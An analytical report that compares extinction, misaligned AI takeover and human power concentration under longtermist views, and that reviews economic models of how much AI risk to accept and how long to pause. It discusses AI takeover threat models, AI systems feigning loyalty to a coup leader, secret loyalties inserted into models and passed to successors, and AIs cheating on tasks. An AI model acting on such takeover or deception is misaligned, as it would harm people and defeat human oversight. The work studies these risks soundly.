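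Survival-first longtermists rank extinction with no successor as the worst outcome because it prevents everything humanity might have achieved. A takeover is nearly as bad if AI successors would create little of value. Sparing some people would barely change this ranking, since they would control only a tiny share of the future's resources. Rule by a few humans is the least bad of the three because humanity survives and might later recover its freedom. But a permanent regime that wasted nearly all of humanity's potential would also be an existential catastrophe and would rank with a takeover.

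Even the first place in that ranking is uncertain. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill wrote that if a biological catastrophe killed all humans, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth was still habitable. If that species' civilisation would be about as good as ours, an AI takeover could be worse than extinction, because the AI would prevent a later species from developing one.

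Trajectory-focused longtermists also see extinction as the loss of the whole future, but they expect surviving civilisations to vary enormously, and they consider a future with more misery than happiness worse than an empty one. They judge a takeover by what the AI would do with the universe, so the survival of a small human population again changes little. A human ruler might create anything from a near-ideal future to a horrific one. Even a kind ruler could make serious moral mistakes permanent. 80,000 Hours illustrates this by imagining that the moral blind spots of the Romans or Victorians had become fixed policy.

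On suffering-focused views, extinction with no successor is the least bad outcome in the long run, because nobody from Earth would spread suffering through space. This ranking assumes that a surviving civilisation would cause more suffering than it relieved. An AI that took over might create minds that suffer, and it or a rival could torture any people it spared or hold them hostage. Human rulers might be worse still, since some people enjoy cruelty or want revenge. Hutchinson disagrees, arguing that the strongest reasons to expect suffering risks concern AI alignment, not humans holding power.

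### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that a misaligned takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

Most of the danger in Greenblatt's estimate comes from industrial growth. AI systems that expanded their industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for materials, killing people as a side effect. He puts the chance of extinction from this at 15%. If humanity escaped it, he expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of people on average, because mass killing might help an AI to win or to keep control. He adds a small chance that the AI would want people dead for its own sake. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance that everyone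 dies and a 75% chance that humanity survives but loses about 35% of people. Together, these give an expected death toll of roughly 50% of people.

The figures would be higher if sparing people took more of the AI's time and resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI might accept that if it cared about people even slightly, or if it hoped to trade with aliens who cared about humans. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that such small motives exist and are strong enough to prevent mass death from industrial growth. They might not save the natural world, though, since the AI could keep people in shelters while it destroyed everything outside.

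MacAskill relies on the same reasoning in his comments on Hutchinson's post. He notes that current civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. A few AIs might keep some humans alive out of concern, nostalgia or scientific curiosity, or to honour promises made to human allies. He thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, humans are more likely than not to survive past 2100, and he may put the chance at 80% or more.

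Tristan Katz replied that there are quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result. A reader of Redwood Research's notes gave one, putting the chance that an AI would care even a little about keeping us alive at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that an AI would care about actual humans only if its training had largely worked, in which case it probably wouldn't have taken over. If the training had only half worked, the AI might fill its world with crude simulated humans who praised it all day.

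In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects to the middle of Greenblatt's range, arguing that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Levin therefore expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or almost everyone, with an average death rate of about 89%. Linch, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, also finds a death rate of around 35% implausible and thinks rates below 5% and above 95% are both more likely.

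The argument that an AI would keep humanity alive because doing so takes few resources is convincing for an AI that already has secure control and plans over millions of years. It is much weaker for an AI that is still fighting for power, impatient, or racing against other AIs. MacAskill's figure is also less informative for people alive today than it seems, because a species can survive when nearly all its members have died.

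For a longtermist, Greenblatt is probably right that these disagreements should change few decisions, since the AI controls the future either way. They matter more if only existing people count. Cutting the chance of a takeover by one percentage point prevents 82 million expected deaths if a takeover kills everyone, but only 41 million if it kills half. By the simple count of lives used earlier, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of a takeover by about 1.5 points to break even if a takeover kills half, instead of 0.8 if it kills everyone.

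### Whether a human takeover would be worse

In his early 2025 essay *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the kind of person who would seize the world with the kind of AI that would. He considers an AI takeover only moderate evidence that the AI's other values are bad.

A person's decision to seize the world reveals more about their character than an AI's would. Davidson expects such people to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Some might also be sadistic or vengeful, whereas developers will try not to encourage those motives in AI. Davidson also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than a superintelligence to make an enormous mistake, perhaps by mishandling a rival's threats, although a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid this.

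Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. People know roughly what humans want, such as friendship, love and games, whereas a future AI's values could be very strange. Many cruel leaders have been cruel in order to stay in power, so one with nothing left to fear might behave better. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

Some commenters on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* thought it was too optimistic about AI values. AI systems often learn goals that differ from the ones their developers intended. One commenter gave the example of a system meant to identify tumours that learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Researchers can usually work out what such a simple system has learned, but the commenter expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise.

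The same critic argued that an AI is much more likely than a person to cause extinction. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, whether as friends, admirers or frightened subjects. As long as humans exist, a bad regime might also give way to a better one.

Another commenter replied that past dictators had practical reasons to spare people because they needed them. The commenter suggested that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI he preferred, and that future dictators might find AI companions funnier, more attractive and more loyal than people. This argument is a fair warning against relying on history, but it doesn't show that most rulers would want to live without other humans.

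A small chance of a sadistic ruler can determine whether human power concentration is better or worse than AI takeover. Suppose an AI that took over would achieve 25% of the value of a good future, which was Christiano's guess for unaligned AIs. Suppose also that a human ruler has a 90% chance of achieving 50% and a 10% chance of creating a future worth -200%. The human ruler would usually do twice as well as the AI, but the expected value of human rule is also 25%. Anyone who gives suffering extra weight should prefer the AI in this example. That would change if the AI had a similar chance of being malicious, and nobody has good evidence about either probability.

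### AI-enabled coups

Human takeover is a realistic comparison only if a small group could gain that much power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would make this possible even in established democracies. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey no one else, or use exclusive access to the best AI to design weapons and hack into military robots.

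The head of an AI company might also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him or her. Those systems would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and the army might eventually buy robots that passed every test and then carried out a coup.

Forethought gives two reasons why longtermists, and not only defenders of democracy, should care about such coups. A coup in the country that leads in AI could allow its leaders to dominate the rest of the world, and AI systems could preserve those leaders' goals indefinitely. The coup might also turn into an AI takeover. If the AI systems were only pretending to be loyal, the new ruler would stay in power only until the systems no longer needed a human leader.

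In a post introducing *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson called the risk of such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. He thought it deserved work even if a human takeover was only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A reader objected that a coup might then be desirable. For example, a coup might destroy 10% of the future's value but end the race between developers, removing a 20% chance of an AI takeover that would destroy all of it. The expected value of the future would then be 90% of its potential with the coup and 80% without it.

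One reply was that if an AI seized a country and then handed power to its human leader, that would be good evidence that alignment was working and that an AI takeover had been unlikely anyway. If the true probability of a takeover was only 5%, the coup would reduce the expected value from 95% to 90%. A coup leader would also have to trust AI systems with enormous power while most of the humans who might have supervised them opposed the plan. This makes a coup a very poor way to prevent an AI takeover. But the reader was right, and Davidson agreed, that anyone trying to prevent coups should check how their work affects the risk from AI itself.

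### Why longtermists pay less attention to extinction

These comparisons matter more now that longtermists' priorities have shifted. In her May 2026 post, Hutchinson observed that people who used to focus on preventing extinction now often worry more about power concentration. This confused her, because the effects of extinction clearly last, while those of most other events fade.

Hutchinson suggested that alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago. AI systems can now work out what people want from a brief, vague request, and their misbehaviour is often easy to understand, as when they cheat to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so an extra person may add less. AI has advanced quickly but without one sudden leap, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control superintelligence but may not give governments enough time to adapt. She also thought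 that the US government had become less respectful of the separation of powers and unusually hostile to AI safety laws.

Other causes might explain the shift without justifying it. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made AI leaders' pursuit of power more vivid, and growing division in American politics made democracy seem more fragile. More people find dictatorship plausible than extinction, so talking about power also helps build a broad coalition. Hutchinson ended up inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but worried that she was partly following the mood around her.

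Hutchinson's readers suggested further explanations. Matthew Rendall wondered whether concern about suffering had made some longtermists less sure that survival is desirable. She replied that longtermists already widely discussed suffering risks before 2015. Ben Millwood questioned whether extinction is as special as she thought. The case for preventing extinction depends, as Thorstad argues, on humanity later becoming much safer. Whatever made humanity safe, such as settling space, might also make its institutions last.

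MacAskill's explanation was that most AI safety work is about who will guide the future, not whether civilisation will continue. He saw a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that permanently stops life from Earth spreading to the stars. He thought an event that meaningfully changes the long-run value of civilisation was more than 50% likely, though doubts about predicting its effects lower that figure somewhat. One reader asked whether he had allowed for mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) in the 1% estimate, or for other technologies that could make the world easier to destroy.

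MacAskill also surveyed attendees at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked them to rank nine areas by where they would put one highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned AI second. AI's impact on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth.

Only 16 people answered. Suppose ten of them ranked power concentration above misaligned AI and six did the opposite. If summit attendees as a whole were evenly divided, a random sample of 16 would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. MacAskill warned that the sample probably wasn't random, since people chose whether to fill in the form.

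The survey also didn't ask which outcome would be worst. MacAskill estimates that people in effective altruism and AI safety put ten to a hundred times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme power concentration. Someone who thought an AI takeover would be several times worse than extreme power concentration could therefore still send the next talented person to work on power concentration.

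### Measures that help against all three outcomes

Better security at AI companies is one of the safest choices for people who disagree about the ranking. Security makes it harder for terrorists to steal a model that could help them build a pathogen, for a rogue AI to copy itself elsewhere, and for an executive to insert secret loyalties into a model. Protecting whistleblowers and being open about what AI systems can do also help outsiders notice each danger early. Audits that look for hidden goals guard against both misaligned AIs and secretly loyal ones.

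Slowing down could help too, if people used the time well. Hutchinson notes that a pause would give the world longer to prepare for all these risks, and MacAskill favours a pause when AI reaches human level. Davidson suggests in his *AI-enabled coups* post that the danger of a coup might persuade people to slow down even if they doubt that AI will be misaligned.

Other measures reduce one risk but can increase another. Sharing powerful AI widely makes a coup harder but could give more people the means to build biological weapons, unless developers can make the shared models safe. Stronger government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could help government officials do so.

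Obedience creates a similar problem. An AI that always follows its operator's orders is less likely to take over for its own ends, but it would also help its operator stage a coup. One that acts on its own values might refuse, but people might be unable to correct it if those values were wrong. A LessWrong article, also called *Extreme power concentration*, suggests training AI to follow the law and requiring several people to authorise important actions. These rules could prevent some coups without leaving the AI free to act on its own values, as long as the people seeking power couldn't rewrite them.

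### Centralising AI development

The conflict is clearest in proposals to merge the leading AI companies into a single national or international project. A single project would face less competition, so it could spend more time on safety. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of such a project, accepts that separate developers may find it harder to maintain high safety standards together.

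Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) doubts that the safety benefit would be large. China might respond by speeding up its own programme, and regulation could restrain Western companies without merging them. A single project would also remove the rivals best able to expose its misconduct. It could sell its services through many companies and accept formal checks on its power, but it might abandon both once it was strong enough. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but warns against confidence in either direction.

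Keeping several AGI projects doesn't guarantee that power stays divided. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened to everyone else. It might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

Suppose centralising would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 8% but raise the chance of lasting rule by a few humans from 5% to 10%. If a takeover would kill half of all people and human rulers would kill nobody, centralising would save 82 million existing people in expectation. If the rulers would instead kill a quarter of all people, the same share of Cambodians that the Khmer Rouge killed, centralising would cause about 20 million more deaths in expectation.

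A longtermist who expects a takeover to destroy 75% of the future's value, and human rule to destroy only 10%, should favour centralising, because it raises the future's expected value by one percentage point. If they instead expect human rule to destroy half the value, they should oppose centralising, because it lowers the expected value by one point. Someone focused on suffering should support centralising only if a takeover would add more than 2.5 times as much suffering as human rule.

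## How discounting and diminishing returns change the acceptable risk

Two people who count the same lives and rank outcomes in the same order can still accept very different risks from AI if they disagree about diminishing returns to consumption (γ) or pure time preference (ρ). *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published as *The AI Dilemma*, Jones, 2024) examines how both affect the extinction risk worth taking for growth and better health. Jones calls the yearly risks in his examples "completely made up" and told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

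### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, an AI raises consumption per person by 10% for every year it runs, five times the usual American growth rate. Each year also carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society decides in advance how many years (T) to run the AI. To simplify the mathematics, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors keep their higher consumption forever.

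Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk of extinction, and u(c) the welfare a person gets from a year of life at consumption c. If consumption starts at c₀, society should choose T to maximise the chance of survival times the welfare of the survivors:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Running the AI for one more year adds a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain, so that δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c). Rearranging this gives the stopping rule:

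v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If the life of an American with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10. Running the AI for the first year gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses 1% of v, which starts at 6, so the loss is 6% of a year's consumption. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from further growth. Society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk is above about 1.7%, the loss exceeds the gain from the beginning, and society should never turn the AI on. At 2%, for example, the first year's loss is 12%.

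How soon v reaches 10 depends on γ.

| Diminishing returns (γ) | Consumption multiplies by | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare and raises v by only about 0.7, so raising v from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. When γ is 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption, so a 57% increase is enough. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. With that value, the best choice would be to run the AI for about eight years, at a total risk of 8%.

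Rich and poor people should also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%.

These results don't depend on population size or ρ. Everyone who would gain from the growth would also lose from extinction, so counting more people, or more of the future, increases the gain and the loss equally.

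### Growth without AI

The first model assumes that the economy stops growing whenever the AI is off. Houlden (2024) extends the paper in a post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreading the risk over the years in which the AI runs. At 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, with γ just above 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, society should not use the AI at all.

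This happens because the AI now adds eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and ordinary growth would eventually produce much of the same wealth. If the AI raised growth to 30%, ordinary growth would make little difference. The comparison matters because the rest of the economy would keep growing if AI development stopped.

### A ceiling on what wealth can add

In Jones's second model, the choice is between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a one-time risk that everyone dies immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, for a life expectancy of 100. With AI, either growth rises to 10% a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. AI may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200. The table shows the risk cutoff for adopting AI.

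| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited growth, same death rate | Unlimited growth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise welfare beyond a fixed ceiling. With γ at 2, an average American has a welfare of 6 on a scale where infinite consumption gives 7. If the economy would otherwise never grow, people should therefore accept a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%, in exchange for infinite wealth. Ordinary growth would slowly bring later generations close to the ceiling anyway, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%.

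With growth of 10% a year, people get most of the way there soon enough that the cutoff is only slightly lower, at 4.9%. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights that such growth would be "just as good as a singularity", because everyone would become as rich as Bill Gates.

If γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economic studies use values above 1.

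The acceptable risk depends as much on how close today's welfare is to its maximum as on γ. Jones's figures imply that Americans already have 86% of the maximum when γ is 2. Growiec and Prettner's assumptions in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that people have more than 99%, which largely explains why their cutoffs were so much lower.

The ceiling also depends on what money can buy. No amount of money could have bought antibiotics in ancient Rome, and AI might likewise make possible kinds of experience that no one can buy today. If AI doubled the ceiling as well as making everyone infinitely rich, while ordinary growth left the ceiling unchanged, the cutoff with γ at 2 would rise from 7% to 54%. The case for caution based on diminishing returns is therefore strongest if AI mainly gives people more of what they already have.

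### Longer lives and extinction "in the same units"

Halving the death rate changes the cutoffs far more than moving from 10% growth to infinite growth does. With γ at 2, infinite growth raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.1%, while halving the death rate raises it to 29%.

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units". Suppose people have a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes and a yearly chance δ of dying in an AI catastrophe. The probability of surviving T years is

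e^(−(m + δ)T)

Suppose AI cuts ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year but adds a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction. Each person's total risk of dying falls from 1% to 0.8% a year, so someone who cares only about staying alive should accept AI on these terms, however rich or poor they are. Extra consumption, by contrast, adds less and less as people approach the maximum well-being it can provide.

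The medical benefits therefore deserve at least as much scrutiny as the growth forecasts, but the paper assumes them without estimating how likely they are.

### Patience can raise or lower the cutoff

Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk only if AI does not extend lives. With γ at 2 and unlimited growth, less discounting lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality.

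The cutoff falls as the discount rate falls because ordinary growth would make distant generations rich even without AI. AI would therefore add little to what they have, while extinction would take everything from them. If the economy would never grow without AI, the cutoff would stay at one in seven at any discount rate. Jones attributes the fall to the infinite future that extinction would destroy, but that can't be the whole explanation, because infinite wealth would also benefit everyone in that future.

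The rise to 91% comes from the way population enters the model. If b is the birth rate and m the death rate, welfare at later dates loses weight at an effective yearly rate of

ρ − b + m

The effective rate is pure time preference minus population growth. Dividing 1 by this rate gives the total weight of the future, measured in years at today's population. In the standard case, the rate is 2%, so the future has a weight of 50 years. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the weight to 67 years.

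In the patient case, the effective rate without AI is 0.55%, so the future counts for 182 years. Halving mortality lowers the rate by the same half a percentage point, to 0.05%, so the future counts for 2,000 years. Because that is about eleven times as much, a planner would accept a 91% risk of extinction to get it. If the discount rate were slightly lower, the future with AI would have infinite weight, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

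### How much depends on population growth

These figures assume that people keep having children at the same rate when they live twice as long. If births and deaths were in balance before AI, the population would grow by 0.5% a year forever. After a thousand years, it would be about 148 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

If the birth rate instead fell as much as the death rate, AI would have no effect on population growth, so the effective discount rate would stay the same and the cutoff would return to 3.1%. On the total view as Jones models it, two people who each live for 100 years count for as much as one who lives for 200, so better medicine matters only if it increases the number of people alive at a time.

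Jones argues that the assumption about births is not important. His example is a world with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, where doubling lifespans doubles the population and a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%. This shows that high cutoffs don't require endless population growth. But 50% is far below 91%, and the population still doubles, so the example doesn't support his claim in cases where the population stays the same size.

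Houlden makes the role of population explicit in Jones's first model. If the population grows at a rate n while the AI runs, the stopping rule becomes

v(c) = g / (δ − n)

Population growth can offset extinction risk. At a yearly risk of 2%, turning the AI on is never worthwhile. If running it also raised the population by 0.5% a year, the net risk would be 1.5%, and it would be worth running for a short period. If the population growth rate equaled the yearly risk, society should never turn the AI off.

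harsimony objects that a high enough rate of population growth would justify suicidal risks, and that a society which faced the same choice repeatedly would be certain to destroy itself. Accepting a 30% risk ten times, for example, leaves less than a 3% chance of survival. In harsimony's version, AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and the cutoff is 52%. It falls to 36% if extra people add less value as the population grows, and to 8% if their value diminishes faster still. The choice of population axiology can therefore matter as much as any forecast about AI.

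Someone who counts only people alive today avoids this problem, because the birth rate drops out of the calculation. With γ at 2, unlimited growth and a pure time preference of 1%, the cutoffs are the same as in Jones's standard case. If that person stops discounting, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 4.8% without health gains, and rises from 30% to 52% with them. Patience therefore still has opposite effects with and without health gains, but the extreme 91% result disappears.

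### Extinction as many deaths

Jones acknowledges that his planner, like Bostrom's go/no-go model, treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He adds that many people think extinction is different, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

In the second model, a small chance of extinction is as bad as a survivable disaster with the same expected number of deaths, even when future generations count. This is because the population grows at a fixed rate, so if a tenth of people die, every later generation is a tenth smaller. In reality, the survivors could repopulate the world within a century or two, so the chance of extinction is much worse for someone who cares about the long-run future.

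The same assumption exaggerates the long-run benefits of better medicine. In the model, every life saved makes the population larger forever. But if land, resources or how many children people want limited the population, saving lives would have little lasting effect on its size. A longtermist who believes populations recover from disasters therefore has reason to reject the highest cutoffs.

### When discounting favours haste

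In Bostrom's models, the main benefit of AI is a much longer life, and pure time preference shrinks that benefit. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of immediate life, while an ordinary life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns on years of life, separately from those on consumption. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Based on studies in health economics, he uses a γ of 0.26 for years of life. This makes a 1,400-year life about 14 times as valuable as a 40-year one, instead of 35 times, and lowers the cutoff without discounting only from 97% to 93%. Adding 3% discounting lowers it to 35%, so most of the total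 drop comes from discounting.

When waiting is possible, the effect of discounting depends on how good life will be after a launch. Let r be the rate at which safety work reduces the remaining risk, and let k be the number of times better life becomes. With the mortality hazards m₀ and m₁ as before, Bostrom's formula for the highest risk at which an immediate launch is better than waiting can be written as

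(m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/k) / (m₀ + ρ + r)

The table applies this formula when safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| 1.5% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 26.4% |
| 3% | 15.1% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 38.8% |

If a successful launch makes life longer but no better, a higher discount rate strengthens the case for waiting. The main harm from delay is that some people die before the launch and lose centuries of life, but an impatient person cares little about those distant centuries. A failed launch would also take away the next few decades of life, which that person still values highly.

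If life also becomes much better, the improvement begins as soon as the launch succeeds. An impatient person dislikes postponing it, so discounting favours haste. Bostrom says the quality gap must be "sufficiently large" for this to happen. By his formula, life has to become only about 23% better at the rate of safety progress in the table, but about 3.4 times as good if safety work removed just 1% of the remaining risk each year.

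This effect has a limit. At a 3% discount rate and the same rate of safety progress as in the table, waiting is better whenever the current risk exceeds 34%, however good life after a launch would be. People can enjoy that life only if they survive the launch, and a short wait makes survival more likely.

### Discounting because humanity might end

A person with no pure time preference can still discount future benefits because humanity might go extinct before they arrive. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that the more likely people think extinction is, the less they value the future and the less reason they have to invest in preventing extinction.

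In the model, a selfish person discounts equally for their own yearly chance of dying (m) and humanity's yearly chance of extinction (M), since either event would end their life. For someone who also cares about their descendants, individual mortality no longer matters if each generation replaces itself, because children can enjoy what their parents don't live to see. Extinction still matters because it would kill the descendants too.

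For example, suppose such a person believes the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. A benefit fifty years away is then worth about 95% as much as one today. If they come to believe the risk is 2% a year, it is worth only 36% as much, and a costly project that pays off in fifty years may no longer seem worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner suggest this helps explain why societies spend too little on preventing climate change, pandemics and dangerous AI.

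They accept an important exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk of extinction, because such measures also give people reason to discount the future less. A programme that permanently cut a 2% yearly risk to 1% would raise humanity's expected survival from about 50 years to about 100, which even a fairly impatient person should value. Most AI safety work is meant to lower extinction risk in this way, so the paradox applies better to projects with other distant benefits, such as restoring a forest.

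The trap is also weaker if the danger from AI comes mostly from a single launch. A one-time 20% risk makes every later benefit worth 20% less, however distant, while a constant 2% annual risk reduces the value of benefits more the further away they are. Growiec and Prettner's most useful suggestion for advocates is that warnings alone may backfire. They speculate that people would act only if convinced that a particular measure, such as pausing dangerous capabilities or funding certain safety research, would succeed.

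### Discount rates in the debate about a pause

Houlden also used Jones's framework to study a six-month pause before deploying an AI that would raise growth to 30% and carry a 1% yearly risk. In his original results, the pause was beneficial only if γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the yearly risk by a tenth rather than a twentieth.

His results on pausing are less secure than those on ordinary growth. In August 2025, he reported an error in the code for a related calculation of the best length of pause, and the corrected code favours pausing in more cases. His result for a six-month pause also looks too pessimistic. With γ at 2 and a 2% discount rate, a six-month delay in his model loses about 0.05% of the future's value, while cutting the yearly risk by a tenth gains about 0.24%, so the pause is worthwhile even though γ is not low.

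Under Bostrom's formula, impatience can favor a longer delay, even though advocates of a pause often appeal to the distant future and their opponents to people who need help now. Suppose the risk from a launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, only existing people count, and AI would make life longer but no better. Someone with no pure time preference would wait a few months, while someone with a rate of 3% would wait more than two years. If AI would also make life twice as good, the person with the 3% rate would launch immediately.

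Patience favours caution much more clearly for someone who counts all generations equally and expects the population to stay the same size. Deaths during the delay make little difference to the total because other people are born. If AI would double the quality of life, the same formula with mortality set to zero gives a launch threshold of 11% at a discount rate of 3%, and about 0.5% at 0.1%. But if AI would make the population grow faster forever, even a small delay, or not launching at all, could prevent an enormous number of lives, and Jones's patient planner would accept a 91% risk.

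Houlden puts the discount rates that the American and British governments use at roughly 2–4%. Those rates are not enough to decide whether to pause AI, because officials would also have to decide whether future generations count, and whether AI would mainly make people richer, extend their lives or improve their lives.

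## How long a pause is worth under each view

A pause in AI development is worth extending as long as another month would do more good than harm. The best wait before the same launch can be less than ten years for someone who counts only living people and more than thirty for someone who cares mainly about future generations.

### The timing rule

Suppose a person wants the best possible chance of living to see a successful launch of superintelligence. Let p be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, r the yearly rate at which safety research lowers that risk, and m the mortality hazard. Waiting a year makes success more likely by about r × p. But the person might die before a launch that would have succeeded, which lowers their chance by about m × (1 − p). Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

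r × p > m × (1 − p)

or, rearranged, as long as p is above m / (m + r). The rule sets a level of risk at which to launch. The starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level.

For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and halves every five years, so r is about 0.139. Bostrom sets m at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because the average person alive today has about 40 years left. In the first year of waiting, that person gains about seven percentage points from the lower risk and loses a little over one point from the chance of dying before launch. The gain shrinks as the risk falls. After about eight and a half years, the risk is down to 15% and the gain no longer exceeds the loss, so it is time to launch.

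An annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts many of the deaths too early. It implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, whereas about 63 million people died in 2025, or 0.77% of the population. At that rate, the best wait is about 16 years, until the risk is 5%. The true wait is somewhat shorter because the death rate among people now alive rises as they age. If it had reached 1% by the time of the launch, the best wait would be about 14.5 years.

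Bostrom also counts the years that people live while they wait, which lengthens the waits from 8.5 to 8.8 years and from 16 to 17.

### The same launch under different views

The rule also works for other moral views if m is the share of the future's value lost by waiting a year. The table uses the same example of a 50% risk that halves every five years.

| What a year of waiting loses | Yearly loss | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
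|---|---|---|---|
| Living people, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 15% | 8.5 years |
| Living people, at the 2025 death rate | 0.77% | 5% | 16 years |
| Humanity's future, through other existential risks | 0.1% | 0.7% | 31 years |
| One year of a billion-year future | 1 in a billion | 1 in 140 million | 130 years |

For people who count only those alive today, the best length of pause depends heavily on the speed of safety research, though faster research doesn't always shorten the pause. At the 2025 death rate, they should wait nine years if the risk halves every two years and 23 years if it halves every ten. If it halves only once a century, they should launch immediately, because the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting.

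In deciding how long to wait, a survival-first longtermist cares most about the other existential risks. If these were 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait would be about 17 years longer. The last row of the table assumes that there are no other risks and that safety research halves the risk from AI 26 times. That is unrealistic, so in practice the wait would end when research stopped making progress.

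Trajectory-focused longtermists also ask how a pause would change the quality of the future. Suppose each year of waiting made the future 0.5% worse, perhaps because an authoritarian government was catching up. With other existential risks at 0.1% a year, this would shorten the best wait from 31 years to 18. If each year of waiting instead made the future 0.2% better, these longtermists should keep waiting as long as the improvement continued.

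Someone focused on suffering needs to estimate how a pause changes the risk of vast suffering. Suppose that risk is 2% if AI is launched today and research removes a twentieth of what remains each year, but the pause adds 0.05 percentage points a year by making conflict more likely. Waiting then keeps lowering the risk for about 14 years, until research removes less each year than the pause adds. If the research didn't address the worst failures and removed none of the risk, even a short pause would do harm.

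### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom calculates the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of the results from his basic model, which counts only living people and uses the 2.5% hazard.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58 years |
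| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
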